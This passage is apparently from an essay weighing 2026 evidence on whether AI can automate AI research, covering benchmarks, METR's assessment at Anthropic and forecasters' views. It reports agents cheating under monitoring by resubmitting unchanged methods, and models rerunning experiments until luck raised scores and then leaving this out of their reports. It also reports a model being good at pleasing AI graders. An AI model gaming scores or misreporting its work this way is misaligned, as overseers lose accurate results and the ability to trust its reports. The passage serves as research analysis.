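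In *AI 2027*, AI research strengthens the loop of search and learning when a fictional company's automated researchers find a more efficient form of iterated distillation and amplification. This advance and a second breakthrough, which lets models reason without writing everything out in words, produce a superhuman programmer.

The company then uses this cheap programming to build environments that teach research judgment and teamwork. In them, large groups of copies receive chips and a research problem, and are scored on how impressive their progress is. The scenario thus relies on premise 6 twice, because models have to judge ordinary work well enough to produce the programmer, and then something has to judge how impressive the research is.

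### Research with a number to improve

AI agents already do well when researchers give them a score to improve. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether agents could reduce ten kinds of model misbehavior, including deception and *sycophancy*, which means agreeing with a user's false belief. Five agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent would choose a method, train a small open model with it for about 30 minutes, receive a score from three to five benchmarks, and post the result for the others to build on.

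For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The variety of benchmarks mattered, because methods that agents developed against a single benchmark didn't generalise.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the researchers had at most eight hours each and couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored methods. Some of the agents' lead therefore comes from making more attempts, and some from selecting the highest score, which was partly luck.

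This is good evidence that search finds better outputs than usual in AI research (premise 1). It doesn't test premise 2, because the agents' model never changed. The agents kept notes on what they had tried, but a new run on another failure would have started with the same Claude Opus 4.8. A monitoring system also caught agents cheating in 2.4 per cent of 1,601 runs, for instance by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance.

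TasteVal isolates the skill of choosing experiments. The model under test describes each experiment, and a second model, the same in every run, writes the code. Jaffe and Sherburn allowed each run up to 40 hours on one chip. They compared 20 models with the best of at least two human experts on each task. A model that reaches the expert's score in half the expert's chip time has a *compute multiplier* of 2.

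The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts'. Multipliers had doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. This rise may also be the best evidence that skill carries over, since Jaffe and Sherburn think it may have come from models becoming more capable in general, without direct training in choosing experiments. The quality of the final results doubled only every 14.6 months.

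Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for new ideas in 540 of the models' final submissions. Most of the stronger ones combined known techniques, and none contained a component new to the literature. The human experts' submissions didn't either, so the tasks may not require one.

In the most relevant experiment, two models could not see the scoring method or the scores on four of the tasks, so they had to invent their own measures of progress.

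| | Multiplier with scores | Multiplier without scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.12 | 0.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.14 | 0.06 |

Hiding the scores cut both multipliers by at least half, although with only four tasks the drop could be chance. The comparison is also unfair to the models, because the human experts had seen their scores. Claude Opus 5.0 still kept about half of its efficiency without a check. If that holds more widely, the lack of a check would slow automated research but not stop it.

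### Harder tests of the whole job

Two later tests gave agents more of the work. Scale AI's RSI (recursive self-improvement) Bench contains 45 tasks from about 60 AI researchers. Each task starts from a working baseline, and agents have up to 12 hours on one chip to improve it (Yi and Gosai, 2026, *Introducing RSI Bench*). The score measures how much of the gap between the baseline and a perfect result the agent closes on a hidden test. If the baseline solves 11 per cent of problems and the agent's version solves 74 per cent, the agent has closed 63 of the 89 percentage points and scores 71 per cent.

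GPT-6.2 Astra came first among 13 models, closing an average of 29.7 per cent of the gap. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released about a month earlier, closed 24.9 per cent. No model averaged more than 6.2 per cent on tasks about pretraining, the stage that supplies the base model for every later round. Agents often stopped early, tested the wrong ideas or took shortcuts. Yi and Gosai conclude that recursive self-improvement hasn't arrived. The scores are hard to interpret without human results for comparison, because a perfect result isn't always achievable.

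In its InnovationEval, Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each to develop a new training technique (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It compared their results with a technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes, which came from a recent paper by human researchers that neither model had seen.

Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement. By a generous estimate, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of the human technique's gains, but it slowed training and seems to have come from older methods. After adjusting for the slower training and excluding gains from lucky reruns, Epoch AI put the figure at 15 per cent. Newer models that had probably been trained on the paper describing the human technique still couldn't match it, so implementing an idea was difficult, as well as coming up with one.

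The human technique set a high bar, since it was a published success and most human research projects don't produce one. The models' reports are more worrying for the loop. Both models reran nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, although their transcripts show that they recognised this would inflate the result. GPT-5.6 Sol's report left the reruns out, and Claude Fable 5's mentioned them only in passing. A loop that trained on research reports would need a filter that catches such reruns, which for now means having people check each result.

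### Faster progress at Anthropic

AI can speed up research long before it can do the whole job. METR, which evaluates AI systems, had staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks from August to October 2026, where they interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

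The central estimate was 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI assistance. On the central figures, AI assistance alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the earlier one.

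Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In a companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

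The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz draws a stronger conclusion in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). He puts this pace several months ahead of the timeline in *AI 2027* and writes that a naive extrapolation leaves less than a year before full recursive self-improvement.

That extrapolation goes beyond what METR measured. Well-specified tasks already have a check, so faster progress on them is weak evidence about tasks that don't. The public figures also don't show how much of the help came from search followed by learning. Agents that write code and run experiments would speed up research even if people still chose every project. Schulman said in Patel's September debate that a model that writes far more code than a person doesn't make a researcher a hundred times more productive, because other parts of the work become the bottleneck.

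*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a METR update on public models, reports that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

### Choosing which research to do

The loop would need a filter for research proposals before it could learn to choose projects. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could serve as one. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals for AI safety research, and experienced researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The final test contains 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers had a strong preference. Baig and colleagues estimate that a human researcher would agree with the preferred choice 77 per cent of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

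With 92 pairs, a model that guessed would score between about 40 and 60 per cent in 95 per cent of tests, so Claude Fable 5's result is barely distinguishable from guessing.

Filtering such pairs with a judge that is right 60 per cent of the time multiplies the odds of a good choice by 1.5, and using a human researcher instead multiplies them by about 3.3. Repeating a weak judgment helps only if its mistakes are random. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that people and AI agents can both miss the same systematic errors and become confident in a wrong conclusion.

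A model could become good at improving a number without learning which numbers are worth improving. Users of GPT-6.2 Astra, which came first on RSI Bench, have complained of something similar. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a model that solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what the user wanted, and that is very good at pleasing AI graders. These are impressions, though, and TASTE is a small test of agreement with people, who may be wrong about which proposals would succeed.

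### What the forecasters disagree about

In the November 2026 essay, Patel expects AI development to follow mathematics, where models went from competition problems to famous open ones within about two years, and expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years. This forecast relies mainly on premise 6, here the claim that AI research is enough like mathematics for the same kind of training to work. The results from Chen and colleagues and from TasteVal support this claim where a number is available. TASTE and InnovationEval count against it, although models have been improving so quickly that a poor result from the summer of 2026 is weak evidence about 2028.

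Erdil expects full automation to take longer, with a median estimate of 2040. That forecast is compatible with the loop's results in Go and mathematics. It requires only that premise 5 fails and the compute for each further gain becomes too expensive, or that premise 6 comes true slowly because many jobs involve physical work, slow results or disputed standards. Someone could accept Patel's view of AI research and still agree with Erdil about the rest of the economy if, for example, better AI researchers couldn't shorten the months it takes to test a battery.

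Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has a more basic objection, though his essay *The Bitter Lesson* is a standard argument for relying on search and learning. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he and Javed, a former student, argue that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, which they call the *big world hypothesis*. They say that whatever a system learns in advance will be an approximation, so it has to keep learning from real experience, and they consider synthetic data "a big mistake".

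Sutton objects to premise 6, especially to practice environments. His objection is persuasive for running a company, where no simulator comes close to the real thing, but weak for mathematics, because the rules of a formal proof are complete. AI research lies between the two. Researchers can run small, real experiments without a simulator, but the results may not hold with more compute, as Khatri and colleagues found for some training methods. Testing an idea at full scale can take months and a large share of a company's chips, so AI researchers are in much the same position as the battery maker.
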